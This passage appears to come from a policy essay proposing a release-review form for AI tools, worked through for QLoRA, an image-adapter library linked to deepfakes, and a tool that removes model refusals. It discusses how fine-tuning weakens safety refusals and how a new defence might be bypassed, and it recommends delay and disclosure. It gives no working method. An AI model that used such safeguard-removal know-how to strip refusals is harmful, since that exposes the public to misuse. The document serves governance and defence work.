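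This rule is lenient towards general methods because withholding them has large downsides and rarely works for long. Someone who thinks that even a small increase in the risk of a biological attack justifies a delay would set a lower threshold for delaying release. The form would show which answer the two sides disagree about, though it can't settle the disagreement.

| | QLoRA in May 2023 | Library for image adapters | Tool built only to remove refusals |
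|---|---|---|---|
| Cost cut | Two thirds of LoRA's memory and half its rent | Mostly time and skill | Small, because removal was already cheap |
| Newly able | Owners of one 48 GB card | Home users who can't program | People who can't fine-tune |
| Specific to harm | No | Partly | Almost entirely |
| Known safeguards | Effect not yet known | Users can add what a developer left out | Removes them on purpose |
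| Substitutes | LoRA on two rented cards | Other free libraries | Many, unless it defeats a new defence |
| Verdict | Publish, with early notice | Publish, with safer defaults | Restrict; delay if it defeats a new defence |

### QLoRA in May 2023

On the first question, assessors should compare QLoRA with LoRA, which people could already use, rather than with full fine-tuning. QLoRA cut the number of rented H100s needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from two to one, which saved about $48 a day. It made a bigger difference on the second question, because someone with a single workstation card could now fine-tune such a model in private.

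Assessors would have learned little from question four at the time. The LLaMA models that Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned had not been trained to refuse requests, so a before-and-after test would have had no refusals to measure. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, which included a chat version that refused harmful requests. Later that year, studies by Qi and colleagues and by Lermen and colleagues showed how easily fine-tuning could weaken those refusals.

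The form would therefore have led to the same release on the same date, plus a message to Meta and a few other developers. The message would probably have changed nothing, because Meta's staff already knew that people could fine-tune open-weight models with LoRA, and a serious attacker could have paid the extra $48.

The more useful change, a safety test that runs automatically after fine-tuning, would have come later. A library's maintainers could complete the form again for each major version, and by the end of 2023 they would have had good reason to add the test. A single review in May could not have led to it, because nobody had yet published the evidence.

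If a method let one desktop computer do the reinforcement learning that took 64 data-centre chips on Kimi K3, the answers to the first two questions would be very different. Early notice would be much more useful, and a government institute should probably test the method before its release.

### A library for image adapters

Suppose a volunteer is about to release a free program that trains an adapter for an open-weight image model from about 20 pictures, with no coding. Most people would use it for things like drawing styles, products or fictional characters. But about 14% of the variants that Hawkins and colleagues labelled were deepfakes of real people, and the share was much higher among new Flux adapters. A reviewer today would have figures for question three that a reviewer in 2022 did not have.

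Delaying release would achieve almost nothing, because other libraries already do the same job, but better defaults could help. The program could detect when the training pictures show the same person's face, ask the user to confirm that the person consents, and record in the adapter file that it depicts someone real. Hosting sites could then find such files without labelling thousands of them by hand, as the researchers had to.

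An offender could delete the check or lie about consent, though casual users may not bother to. The check would annoy some innocent users, such as parents making a picture book about their own child, but it would take them only a few seconds. In this case the form changes what the volunteer releases without delaying the release. An independent programmer could also do the work it requires, unlike a months-long study of possible misuse.

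### A tool that only removes refusals

The answers for this tool depend heavily on whether it does anything new. Many free programs and altered models are already available, so one more program of the same kind would help an attacker very little. The tool also has some legitimate users, including researchers who test safeguards and people whose models refuse harmless requests. Under the rule, a hosting site could make users request access, but it would have to treat all similar tools alike, because restricting only the newest would send people to the older ones.

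A tool that defeats a new defence, such as Muhamed and colleagues' decoy, is different. If a programmer found a cheap way around the decoy and put it into an easy-to-use program, casual users would regain something they had lost and could not get another way. Under the form, the programmer should then tell the defence's inventors and the developers who use it, and delay the program while they work on a better version. Meanwhile, the programmer could share the code with researchers who agree not to pass it on.

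The delay would keep the easy attack from casual users for a while and could stop a developer from releasing another model with a defence that no longer works. It would not repair models people had already downloaded. If the developers had done nothing by the end of a fixed period, such as 90 days, the programmer should publish at least the finding, so that other people stop relying on the defence.

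The form could change a decision most in this case, but the author is also least likely to fill it in. Academic researchers who break a safeguard often discuss the risks already, as Muhamed and colleagues did, but someone who wants to give everyone an unrestricted model has no reason to warn its developer or wait. A hosting site would have to complete the form itself after the upload, when the first users may already have copies.
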